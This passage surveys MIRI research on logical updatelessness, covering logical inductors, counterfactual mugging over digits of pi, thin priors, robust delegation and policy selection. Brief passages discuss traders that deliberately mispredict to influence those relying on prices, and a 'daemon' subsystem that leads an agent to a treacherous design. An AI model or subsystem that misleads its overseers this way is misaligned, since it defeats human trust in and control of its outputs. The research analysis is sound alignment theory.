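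A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let q(m) be the probability, in the limit of unlimited computing time, that a string begins with the first m binary digits of pi. This probability can only fall as m grows. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved a result that keeps it above some fixed positive number for any sequence that a program can compute, and the digits of pi are such a sequence. The values q(m) therefore settle at a positive limit q. Given that the first m digits match pi, the probability that they still match as far as some later digit M is

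$$\frac{q(M)}{q(m)} \;\ge\; \frac{q}{q(m)}$$

and the right-hand side approaches 1 as m grows. This holds however distant M is. With a long enough beginning to go on, the limiting inductor is almost certain of every later digit, and the distributions at finite stages approach the same answer as they run.

For the mugging, let r be the probability that the inductor gives to "even", which is the true answer. Paying is then worth

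$$-10r + 100(1 - r)$$

dollars, which is positive only if r is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A powerful inductor goes well past that point. At 99 per cent, the value of paying is −$8.90, and the agent chooses the policy of refusing before its deductive part has reported anything. Keeping the deduced facts away from the choice of policy has achieved nothing, because the prior already contains the relevant one.

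*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a later essay that grew out of a discussion with Demski, considers a version in which Omega asks the agent for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided it would have paid. An agent that uses a powerful universal inductor values the policy of paying at about $2 when the digit is really 1, so it adopts the policy. When the digit is really 0, it values the policy at about −$1 and refuses. So it agrees to pay only when it is confident that Omega will not ask. One side of the 2009 LessWrong thread had recommended exactly this, and Nesov's reply that Omega would alter the digit inside the agent's own reasoning applies here too.

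### How traders learn facts out of sight

One could try to avoid the problem by stopping the inductor early, before it becomes confident about the digit, but an agent needs to think for longer to judge its policies well, and its prior changes as it thinks. Benson-Tilsen illustrated this conflict with a late digit of pi in *Open problem*, written soon after Garrabrant's post.

Suppose someone conditions a universal inductor on enough statements to define pi, and then asks whether a very distant binary digit is 1. At an early stage the probability is about one half, because no trader has had time to calculate the digit. At a much later stage it is close to 0 or 1, depending on the true digit. The conditioning statements are the same both times, and nobody has given the inductor a theorem about the digit.

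The price changes because the traders have more computing time every day, and eventually some of them can calculate the digit. If it is 1 and the price is still 50 cents, those traders buy. The algorithm has to find prices that leave the traders nothing to gain, so it raises the price towards $1. The inductor has then updated on the result of a computation, even though it never received that result through the channel meant to supply theorems.

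An updateless agent can ignore an ordinary observation by not conditioning on it, but it can't ignore the digit this way because the digit is already part of the prices. Benson-Tilsen objects that if the calculation returned 0, there is no reasonable way to find out from the later inductor what its beliefs would have been if the calculation had returned 1. The early inductor was still uncertain about the result, but going back to it means losing everything else learned since then, including what was learned about the consequences of different policies.

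Conditioning the later inductor on the false result is not a reliable substitute. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar case. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have mentioned the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. After the proof of 1994, logic allows any answer. An inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about the question while the proof is far off, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this, and in the limit the inductor assigns probability zero to the theorem being false. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

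*Doubts about Updatelessness* explains why it would be so hard to find the traders that can predict the digit and feed them a false one, as Nesov's Omega does to an ordinary program. The traders include every efficient method of prediction. Some calculate pi by familiar algorithms and others by algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, estimate digits by random simulation, or check their own calculations and return an error if anything has changed. A group of traders could also store digits of pi in the price of a sentence that few others trade. To make them all predict the false digit, Omega would have to falsify the mathematics these methods rely on, then whatever that relies on, until the changes spread throughout mathematics.

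The old objection to Omega's surgery is therefore much stronger for universal inductors, because they are designed to use every efficient method. It does not rule out such surgery on every agent, since it has less force against a simple program that calculates pi in one place and never checks the answer.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought hidden updating was an important problem even apart from decision theory. Some traders might pursue their own goals and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. So at any finite time, people might have reason to distrust even an inductor that had run long enough to learn every logical fact they knew. The commenter preferred to study the problem as one about belief. Benson-Tilsen asked for a thin logical prior, a computable prior that contains enough information for choosing policies but does not incorporate new logical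 facts as it is computed more precisely.

### Updatelessness about computations

In *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, Garrabrant argued that the attempt failed because universal induction models uncertainty about which theory one is in, but not about what a computation will output. He introduced the phrase "logical updatelessness" for updatelessness about computations, and considered updatelessness about the logical system itself mostly a distraction.

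If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, a logical inductor's price for it stays strictly between $0 and $1 even in the limit. The sentence is true in some consistent worlds and false in others, and both kinds keep some weight. An agent could therefore use a universal inductor to be updateless about which additional axioms hold, much as it can be updateless about a coin flip. A digit of pi is different because the axioms settle it, and more computing time removes the weight from the wrong answer.

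Garrabrant made a similar criticism of earlier research on logical uncertainty. Much of it, including the prior Demski proposed in 2012, concerned probability distributions over complete theories, which settle every sentence. Garrabrant thought this had mostly distracted people from uncertainty about computations. A commenter replied that nobody had studied complete theories for their own sake. The commenter said that asking what a halting oracle would output was a useful analogy for asking what a long-running computation would output, but agreed that it was time to move on.

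The history of logical induction partly supports the commenter. Garrabrant and colleagues say they use Demski's 2012 framework, and they credit him with the first formal statement of one of the properties on their list. The analogy is reasonable for forming beliefs, since in both cases a reasoner must assign probabilities to claims it cannot yet check. It is less helpful for choosing policies. A reasoner without an oracle may never learn some of the oracle's answers, so it can remain uncertain about them without effort. But a long-running computation eventually finishes, and a logically updateless agent must then choose as if it did not know the result.

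## Why it was called a central open problem, 2017–2019

By the start of 2017, MIRI's researchers had a good theory of how beliefs about computations should improve, but they had not identified a fixed state of belief from which an agent could choose its policies. In three posts that year, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Scott Garrabrant argued that this problem affects any agent that learns by thinking, even one that never faces a predictor like Omega.

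Benson-Tilsen and Garrabrant both argue from reflective stability, which an agent has if it would largely endorse continuing to use its own decision theory. Benson-Tilsen regards this as the most basic protection against instrumental goals, the subgoals a machine adopts as means to its other goals, and thinks a safe agent arguably needs some such protection. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant called updatelessness basically the only known way to make an agent reflectively stable, and called logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory. If both are right, nobody knows how to build a realistic agent that would choose to keep its own decision theory.

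### When learning changes what an agent cares about

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* develops an idea that Jessica Taylor, a co-author of "Logical Induction", had put to him in conversation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that updates on its observations has a reason to bind its later self. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging it wants to be a payer, and after heads it will refuse.
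2. One can describe this conflict as a change of goals. Before the toss, the agent trades money in the heads world against money in the tails world. After heads, nothing that happens in the tails world affects its choice, so in practice it has stopped caring about that world.
3. The agent cannot obviously avoid this by caring only about the real world and treating the rest as uncertainty. Its observations always fit many possible worlds, so it needs weights that determine how much one world counts against another.
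4. For observations, updateless decision theory cures this by fixing the weights at the start.
5. An agent with limited computing power is in the same position with computations. It has to give weight to worlds that are in fact inconsistent, and it removes the weight when a calculation exposes them. So its goals change again, and again it wants to bind its later self.
6. Nobody knows how to fix the weights in this case.

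Benson-Tilsen calls the weights a caring measure. If c(w) is the weight on world w, the agent values a policy π at

$$V_c(\pi) = \sum_w c(w)\, u(w, \pi)$$

The sum uses only the product of a world's probability and its utility, so halving the probability affects the agent's choices in the same way as halving how much it cares about that world. In the mugging over a digit of pi, the calculation reduces the probability of "odd" from one half to zero without changing the utility function u. But the agent still wants different things before and after the calculation, much as two people with different goals do.

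A critic could reject the second step by arguing that the agent only ever cared about the real world and has now learned that the odd digit was never part of it. Benson-Tilsen's third step answers this fairly well for observations, because they never narrow the possibilities to a single world, and the weights on the remaining worlds are still partly a matter of choice. The answer is weaker for arithmetic, which does settle the digit. But the instability remains whether the change is called a change of goals or an improvement in knowledge, because the earlier agent would still give something up to stop its later self from refusing.

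The conflict arises even when the agent trusts its later self's accuracy. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. An agent with such beliefs expects its later self to be right about the digit, but still does not want that self to act on the answer when Omega asks for money.

### Thin priors and small priors

The prior Benson-Tilsen asked for would have to meet four requirements. The first is updatelessness, which means that as the agent computes a thin prior more precisely, the prior should not start to penalise worlds for violating additional logical facts unless someone explicitly conditions on those facts. He would accept a prior that is "updateless enough", perhaps judged by whether the resulting agent is stable.

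The prior must also be accurate about the consequences of policies, since the agent uses it to choose between them. This is in tension with the first requirement. The agent can recognize that paying is worth $45 only if the prior is accurate about what Omega's program does when it examines an agent that pays, and that is itself the result of a computation. A thin prior would therefore have to be accurate about some computations and uncertain about others, and nobody has a general rule for deciding which.

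Third, the agent must be able to learn from computations. It operates in a complicated world and would be useless if it ignored everything it worked out. A policy can use the results of computations the same way it uses observations, as in Demski's 2015 proposal.

Benson-Tilsen's last requirement is that the prior be "thin, not small". He attributes the idea of a small prior to Christiano. A small prior is a finite state of belief that the agent computes once. The agent uses it to choose which computations to run next, uses their results to choose what to do after that, and so on. This resembles what decision theorists call "Son of X", the agent that an agent following theory X would build to replace itself. The 2012 AI that had to write a program to face Omega was also building its own replacement.

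A small prior probably gives a stable agent, but Benson-Tilsen thought this stability somewhat trivial. Once the early state has handed over control, people can say little about the agent except that it does whatever seemed best at that moment, which makes it hard to predict how the agent will behave a year later. The agent would keep using a thin prior as its beliefs for scoring policies, so people who understood the prior would understand something lasting about the agent. He allowed that a small prior would do if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later computations and people understood it well enough to align it. The difference between small and thin priors therefore depends partly on how well people can analyse what follows from the early state.

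He also considered what kind of mathematical object to look for. The simplest candidate is a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, the form universal inductors take. A program must also be able to compute it quickly once given a finite list of computations and their results. A more general candidate is a function that takes such a list and returns a distribution, which would be the agent's best guess about what is true in a counterfactual world where those computations have the listed results.

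The two candidates can give different answers because observing a fact differs from bringing it about. A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but pushing its needle down by hand is not. Conditioning a single distribution in the usual way handles only suppositions about what is observed. Someone who supposes that a digit calculation returns "odd" may instead want to suppose an intervention, which changes the result and what follows from it but leaves the rest of mathematics alone. Benson-Tilsen left both options open and also suggested that the function might take the agent's own action as a further input.

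A thin prior may have some logical facts built in. Omega cannot profitably offer the agent a deal that depends on those facts, but Benson-Tilsen saw no harm in that, because no earlier version of the agent had made commitments while unsure of them. This partly answers Dai's question of whether agents must honour deals they would have made before they knew that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent built knowing it need not, but the question is still open for an agent that had to discover it.

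Benson-Tilsen had doubts about his own request, because counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as probabilities and utilities are. If so, what counts as a good thin prior would depend on human judgement and might have no mathematical definition. He also found the problem philosophically odd. In ordinary probability theory, someone who wants to assume nothing beyond the available information can choose the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most spread out of those that fit the information. A thin prior would do the same for the results of computations, but finding it seems to require thinking about what to think without doing any of the thinking.

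### The purely epistemic version

The commenter who worried about traders predicting badly on purpose thought this problem of belief mattered more than the one about decisions. People who rely on an inductor's prices need to know when to trust them, even if they never face a predictor. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes a similar danger, where a "daemon" is a part of a system that pursues its own goals. In its example, the daemon knows something the main agent cannot observe, and the agent chooses a rocket design that works but is treacherous. This weakness would be strange in an ideal agent. Logical inductors have a version of it because traders know some facts about computations before the inductor does.

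The person answering the commenter conceded that the epistemic version is probably more widely useful, for example in informed oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. But they thought the decision problem was also interesting because the caring measure changes at all. What an agent cares about apparently cannot be fixed if the agent has to learn logical facts, although it is natural to think of it as fixed. They had begun to wonder whether maximising expected utility was the wrong description of a good agent.

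Solving the epistemic problem would not solve the other one. Suppose every trader were honest and every price were the best estimate possible in the time available. The price of "the digit is even" would still go to $1 once the calculation finished, and an agent that used that price to choose policies would refuse to pay Omega.

### Actions an agent never observes

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, April 2017) described what goes wrong when an agent makes decisions using a logical inductor's prices. The first obstacle, which Benson-Tilsen had expected in his own scheme, is that an agent does not observe the results of actions it never takes. In Garrabrant's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, taking whichever the inductor expects to be better. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends it on contracts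 that value taking the $10 at almost nothing. The contracts are void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent relies on the resulting prices and takes the $5, so the trader loses no money and can do the same the next day. Garrabrant showed that there is a logical inductor with which the agent settles on $5 for ever.

One repair is to force the agent to explore, by making it take any action that the inductor considers sufficiently unlikely. The agent then takes the $10 almost every time. However, a rare exploratory action could be disastrous, and exploration only shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Garrabrant illustrated the second fault with the utility function

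$$U_n = A_n + 100 \cdot P_n(A_n = 5)^{1000}$$

where A is the amount the agent takes on day n and P is its own inductor's probability. The power of 1000 means that the bonus requires near certainty: a probability of 99.99 per cent brings about $90, but 99 per cent brings less than a cent. An agent that took the $5 with almost complete reliability would get close to $105. On any given day, though, the inductor has already set its price when the agent acts, so an unexpected switch to the $10 gains $5 and costs nothing. The agent learns from these switches, settles on the $10 and loses the bonus.

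A commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle does not need to explore, so the first obstacle might come from the approximation rather than the ideal it approximates. Sam Eisenstat replied that proofs do solve the simple choice between $5 and $10, but that the aim was to handle decisions whose consequences an agent lacks the computing power to prove and must learn by generalising from experience.

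### The hidden bit

The second obstacle is the absence of updatelessness for computations. Garrabrant's example has an agent that uses an inductor P and a predictor that uses a much stronger inductor Q. Each day also has a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal chances. The agent knows the day's bit. The predictor does not learn it until long afterwards, but it has perfectly accurate beliefs about what the agent would do if someone fed it either value. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

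$$U_n = A_n + b_n \cdot 100 \cdot Q_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0)^{1000}$$

The agent therefore gets a bonus only when the bit is 1, and then it gets up to $100 if the predictor is confident that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

An agent that knows the bit has no reason to take the $5 in either case. If the bit is 0, the second term is zero and $10 beats $5. If the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would do in the other case, which its present choice does not affect, and $10 beats $5 again. An agent that learns from experience therefore settles on the $10 almost always, whatever the bit. The values of the four possible policies, for a predictor that is certain and correct, are:

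| Taken when the bit is 0 | Taken when the bit is 1 | Utility when the bit is 0 | Utility when the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |

The best policy gives up $5 when the bit is 0 and collects $110 when it is 1. At even odds, it averages $57.50, while the agent averages $10. The policy still beats always taking the $10 as long as the probability of a 1 is above 1/21 (just under 5 per cent).

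The problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with $5 as the payment and $100 as the prize. In both, the agent wants to commit itself in advance. Here, an agent that has not yet seen the bit, and knows that it will take the $10 either way, would rather commit itself to taking the $5 blindly, since that raises its average from $10 to $55. Garrabrant considered this failure of reflective stability a bad sign for any decision theory, because people have little basis for understanding what an agent will do if it wants to replace its own decision theory.

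A strong predictor removes the trouble with exploration. Q can tell when the agent is about to explore, so an agent that did not know the bit would learn by exploring that taking the $5 is worthwhile. No amount of exploring helps once the agent knows the bit, because on days when the bit is 0 it sees only that the $5 is worse, and on days when the bit is 1 it cannot test what it would have done after a 0.

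In one respect this example is easier than one that uses a digit of pi. Garrabrant's bits are randomly drawn truth values of sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor disproves, so the predictor can suppose either value without contradiction. They stand in for a computation that the agent has finished and the predictor has not. An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve the problem with updateless decision theory, by going back to the prior in which the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. An inductor has no such prior to return to, because Garrabrant requires P to withstand even traders who can look up the bits, so its prices already reflect them.

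### Secrets and poker

Garrabrant conceded that the hidden bit looks contrived but said that the same thing happens all the time. Someone who does not know a secret may still want to preserve plausible deniability, for example by declining to answer questions that they could answer harmlessly. This can hurt them socially, but they accept that in order to behave the same way whether or not they know a secret, so that their silence would reveal nothing if they did. He wrote that poker is all about this. If a player bets high only on strong hands, the other players can infer from the bets what that player holds.

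*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a small card game in which the cost can be calculated. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses give him a reason to state his true belief, and he reasons well about how Alice plays.

Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will assume a hidden card is high and say 1, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her expected loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob has to say one half every time, and she loses 25 cents whatever she holds. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to keeping the card hidden.

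If Alice draws the low card, keeping to that policy costs her 25 cents, and she would have benefited from it only if she had drawn the high card. Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. It is a more persuasive example than Omega because Bob needs only to understand Alice well, and many people would agree that a sensible player keeps the card hidden. It also suggests why the logical version could arise in practice. If the card were replaced with something Alice has worked out and Bob has not, such as whether a code they both use has a mathematical weakness, she would have the same reason to act as if she did not know.

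This example supports updatelessness about a particular fact that others do not know, but it does not show that an agent choosing policies should ignore everything it has computed. If Bob can work out the answer himself, Alice gains nothing by hiding it.

### A weaker reasoner directing a stronger one

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, posted on 27 October 2017, tries to explain why the logical case is much harder than the empirical one. Garrabrant uses "robust delegation" for problems in which a limited agent has to get a more powerful agent to do what it wants. The limited agent starts in control because it designs the other, but it has difficulty keeping that control. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI system.

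His argument begins with the models in which updatelessness works. The agent in these models is logically omniscient and learns only from observations, so it starts out as powerful as it will ever be. It can consider every policy at the outset and choose the best. Its later selves follow that policy without thinking, so in effect the only agent is the one at the beginning of time.

An agent that learns by computing becomes a better reasoner over time. At its first stage, it cannot hold a complete policy that assigns an action to every possible set of logical results. Twenty calculations with yes-or-no answers have 1,048,576 possible sets of results, and the number of ways to assign "pay" or "refuse" to each set has more than 315,000 digits. The early agent instead chooses a complicated program whose reasoning it cannot follow in advance. A logically updateless agent therefore has to hand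 control to a stronger reasoner that it does not understand, whereas an empirically updateless agent hands control to a simple policy that it understands.

Garrabrant also puts the argument in terms of stability. If an agent's earlier and later selves are never to want different things, a single centre of control must last for its whole life. That centre must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the late agent must keep following it. The late agent is then a powerful optimiser working for something much simpler than itself.

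Much of the contrast between easy and hard cases comes from the idealised models. A real agent that wanted to be updateless only about coin tosses would also have too many policies to survey. *Embedded Agency* makes this point about updateless decision theory in general, which asks a smaller, earlier self to optimise over all possible reactions to observations, when choosing a single action is already hard. In the logical case, making the early self more powerful does not solve the problem. An early agent able to work out how to respond to every result would work out most of the results along the way, and so lose the ignorance that updatelessness requires.

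The parallel with people and AI systems is closest when seen from the stronger party's side. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and someone could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions. A late-stage agent that honours its early self faces a similar problem. It knows that the digit is even, but it has to act for a self that gave half its weight to the digit being odd, which arithmetic rules out.

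The early agent has to trust its smarter later self, and a person who builds a machine smarter than themselves has to trust the machine in the same way. MIRI's agenda had named this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. It resembles how a person about to visit a new city plans the driving route but trusts their later self to find the way on foot. The existing mathematical results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a "good enough" outcome instead of the best one.

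Unlike the early agent, people cannot write out exactly what they want, and an AI system pursuing a slightly wrong version of it may do great harm. The early agent's utility function is written down and its later self inherits it unchanged, so the two disagree only about weights. Solving logical updatelessness would not solve the problem of specifying human goals. A general account of how a weak reasoner can safely direct a strong one may help more with logical updatelessness than logical updatelessness would help with it, since such an account would probably apply to an agent's own later stages.

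Two days before Garrabrant's post, *Predictable Exploration* (2017) had suggested a crude way to hand over control, which it called a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". An inductor would run for a short time and choose how to respond to one that runs much longer.

### Its place in *Embedded Agency*

MIRI treated these arguments as part of its main programme. Its fundraising posts of December 2017 linked to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* and the post on delegation. In the autumn of 2018, Demski and Garrabrant began publishing a survey of the field in instalments, including *Decision Theory* on 31 October. The survey became the paper *Embedded Agency* in 2019.

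The survey compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head with all its consequences. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may rewrite parts of herself or meet copies of herself. Standard theories describe Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear account of Emmy. They divide the work into decision theory, world-models that fit inside the agent, robust delegation, and subsystem alignment, which is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it.

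Demski and Garrabrant list logical updatelessness as one of three major open problems under decision theory, alongside logical counterfactuals and environments that contain copies or trustworthy predictions of the agent. They define it as the problem of combining Dai's updateless decision theory, which is thoroughly Bayesian, with logical uncertainty, which is much less so.

The Bayesian part matters because an updateless agent makes every decision from its prior, so the prior must contain every situation the agent will meet. Emmy has to be able to think of new possibilities, so her earlier self does not know enough to decide everything. She also cannot simply adopt a prior over mathematics and treat theorems as observations. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic, so any prior she could compute gives no weight to a fully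 correct hypothesis. Her beliefs can swing back and forth as she conditions on one theorem after another, unless someone restricts the subject and chooses the prior carefully.

The problem comes up again in the chapters on world-models and delegation. Demski and Garrabrant observe that Bayesian updating is the main known way to think of an agent as remaining one agent over time. The Dutch book argument is in effect that, without such updating, an agent's ordinary bets on Monday, with no predictors involved, will work at least slightly against its bets on Tuesday. Embedded agents cannot update in the Bayesian way, and agents that do not "tend to get into wars with their future selves". The chapter on delegation considers updateless decision theory as a way to end such wars, and cites Garrabrant's post on the trouble with asking a smaller self to choose for a larger one.

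Demski and Garrabrant describe their survey, *Embedded Agency*, as largely a rearrangement of the 2014 agenda, but they changed the reasons given for the work. Soares and Fallenstein had presented their topics as useful to understand for aligning AI systems. *Embedded Agency* presents them as parts of a central mystery about how agents can exist at all, closer to science than to engineering. Demski and Garrabrant worried that developers would build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is. They thought it unlikely that researchers would clear up the confusion merely by making systems more capable, and acknowledged in a footnote that evolution produced human brains without any such understanding. They did not expect the failure to solve a particular puzzle on the list to cause future machines to fail, and for most puzzles they drew no direct connection to a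 way an AI system might go wrong.

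## Letting an earlier stage of the reasoner choose, 2017–2019

While Garrabrant was explaining why logical updatelessness was hard, Demski looked for ways to get some of its benefits without a thin logical prior. In May 2017 he proposed judging a strategy by its average result over a long series of similar problems. In December he proposed letting a logical inductor choose a policy at an early stage, before it has learned the facts it ought to ignore, and having a later stage carry the policy out. The December method handles most of the standard puzzles, but Demski found no principle for deciding how early the inductor should choose.

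### Averaging over a sequence of problems

Garrabrant had named two obstacles to decision theory with logical inductors: agents do not observe the results of actions they never take, and they cannot ignore what they have computed. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski asked whether solving the first would help with the second. He imagined a trusted formal system, LC, that proves what would have happened if an agent had followed another strategy. Because LC is assumed to be correct, the agent is right to leave $10 if LC proves that taking it would have been worse than taking $5.

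Nobody has such a system, and it would not be enough to make an agent pay in the counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi. An agent that has calculated that the digit is even can see that paying costs it $10, and no sensible account of what would have happened if it paid makes the digit odd. Demski therefore considered a series of muggings, each using the next digit of pi. Around half the digits are odd, so with a $10 payment and a $100 prize, an agent that always pays gains about $45 per mugging on average, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

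His agent, which follows what he called average decision theory, has a finite list of strategies. Before each problem, it uses LC to find the average utility that each strategy would have earned on all the earlier problems. If it has been using strategy X, it switches to strategy Y before problem n only if

$$\bar U^{Y}_{n-1} > \bar U^{X}_{n-1} + \varepsilon$$

where each term with a bar is a strategy's average over the first n − 1 problems and ε is a small margin that stops the agent from switching back and forth for ever.

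Demski proved that this agent's long-run average is at most ε below that of the best strategy on its list, under two conditions. Each strategy's average must settle to a limit, and early mistakes must not affect that limit, so that two strategies that eventually agree for good have the same long-run average. In the proof, once the averages have nearly settled, no other strategy can move ahead of the current one by more than ε, so the agent stops switching. From then on it acts like one of its strategies and earns the same average in the limit. If the averages are too hard to calculate, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates of them and keep the same guarantee.

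The method gives weight to odd digits without supposing that an even digit is odd, because other problems in the series have odd digits. A commenter described this as introducing artificial logical uncertainty. Demski agreed, and added that it was like pretending not to know which problem in the series one is facing.

The choice of series then plays the role of a prior. If the series includes only the muggings in which the digit is even, always paying averages −$10 and the agent refuses, although the individual muggings are unchanged. Demski thought good results might be guaranteed on several series at once, but only if none of them is part of another, which excludes this example. He also doubted that anyone could remove the margin or the restriction to a finite list of strategies, and he noted that the agent ignores the permanent effects of its early choices. He still thought the approach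 had "the right flavor", because convergence to the best available strategy may be the most one can ask of a decision theory that allows for logical uncertainty.

### Policy selection with an inductor

The December proposal does not need LC. It grew out of a problem with random exploration, which only shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski pointed out that if an earlier stage of an inductor does the exploring, the exploration can be random to that stage but predictable to anyone who computes for longer.

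*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this idea into a procedure. For the problem numbered n, the agent runs an inductor only as far as an early stage f(n), where f is a function that grows slowly. Demski's example is the logarithm of n. With logarithms to base 2, the policy for the millionth problem would come from about day 20 of the market. The agent has a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the prices on day n and returns an action. The early stage estimates the agent's utility given each policy and usually chooses the best, though now and then it tries one at random. The agent then runs the inductor to day n and gives its prices to the chosen policy. Leaving out the exploration and simplifying the notation, this is

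$$p^* := \operatorname*{argmax}_{p \in \Pi_n} \; E_{f(n)}\big(U \mid \text{policy} = p\big), \qquad \text{action} := p^*(P_n)$$

where the expectation comes from the early stage and P with the subscript n stands for the later prices.

Garrabrant's failed 2016 construction also chose a policy and then applied it to deduced facts, but its prior kept incorporating the digits of pi as it ran. Here the agent stops updating the beliefs it uses to score policies. It can still use what it learns later, because the policy responds to the later prices.

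The list of policies must grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast. With many new policies on the list, most of the estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overrated. Demski relies on the traders to correct this. If the top policies are consistently overrated, a trader can find all those near the top and bet against them. The list only needs to grow slowly enough to give a trader time to do this, though Demski did not work out the exact rate.

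This early stage resembles the small prior that Benson-Tilsen attributed to Christiano and, like that prior, it could hand over control to any program. Demski thought that in practice the useful policies would be simple and would leave most of the reasoning to the later inductor. One such policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value under the later prices.

### What the early stage must know about a mugging

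Demski showed that in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, an agent using policy selection learns to pay, provided that the digit is too hard for the market to calculate by the early stage. The agent's later stage knows that the digit is even, but it follows the policy it received and pays anyway. If someone offers the agent an ordinary bet on the digit, the early stage can choose a policy of betting according to the later price. Slepnev's group wanted this combination at the 2013 workshop, where it depended on a designer choosing which facts to leave open.

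The early stage must be ignorant of the digit, or at least unsure enough. At stakes of $10 and $100, it values paying above refusing as long as its price for "even" is below about 91 cents. But it must also understand the game. Suppose it gives even and odd equal chances, and thinks that if the digit is odd, Omega rewards an agent that would pay with probability t and an agent that would refuse with probability s. The advantage of paying is then

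$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100)(t - s)$$

dollars, which is positive only if t exceeds s by more than ten percentage points. An inductor that has barely started may have no idea that Omega treats the two kinds of agent differently. It would then refuse, despite being perfectly ignorant of the digit.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Too much knowledge can also cost an agent money when there is no impossible world to consider. An example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may take either the second of two boxes or both. A predictor puts $1,000 in the first box, and puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it expects the agent to take the second box alone. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. Once it knows whether the second box is full, it sees that taking both is worth an extra $1,000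 in either case, and takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, by reasoning in general terms that such an agent will always take both, so it leaves the second box empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) credits the puzzle to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Slepnev, who had published a version in 2011. The 2015 post compares two arrangements of agents and predictors that search for proofs. One searches in Peano arithmetic, and the other searches for shorter proofs in set theory, a stronger system that can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

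When the agent uses set theory and the predictor uses arithmetic, the agent can trust the predictor. It proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, takes one box, and gets the money. When they swap systems, the agent traces the predictor's whole computation but cannot prove in general that its predictions are correct. The agent takes both boxes, and because the predictor proved in advance that it would, it gets only $1,000. One commenter thought taking both boxes might be right for an agent that does not know whether its predictor's system is consistent, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would get it nothing.

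In Demski's version with inductors, the predictor runs its market to day g(n), which falls between the early stage f(n) and day n. It fills the second box if its price for "the agent will take one box" is at least 95 cents. An agent that decides on day n already knows what is in the box, so it takes both, and the predictor learns to leave the box empty. Ordinary exploration makes this worse, because when the agent explores by taking one box, the predictor has not foreseen it and the agent gets nothing.

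With policy selection, the predictor has time to repeat the early stage's calculation and see which policy it chose. If the early stage tries taking one box, even as an experiment, the predictor fills the box. The early stage learns that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000, so it settles on taking one. It could do slightly better with a policy that takes one box just over 95 per cent of the time, since the predictor would still fill the box and the average payoff would be almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to the probability it assigns to the agent taking one box, always taking one box is best.

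This works only if the early stage does not yet know the predictor's output and has enough experience or understanding to see that the output is linked to its choice of policy. If it already knew the output, it would treat it as fixed and reason like the agent on day n.

Demski distinguished this puzzle from counterfactual mugging in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (February 2018). In Agent Simulates Predictor, which he called an "all-upside" case, the agent that follows the earlier policy itself gets the $1,000,000. In counterfactual mugging, which he called "mixed-upside", the agent that pays only loses, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the prior.

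A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. An agent facing an empty box gains nothing by taking it, but being an agent that would take it prevents that situation from arising. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment rules out some possibilities and is a clear improvement however the odds shift, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

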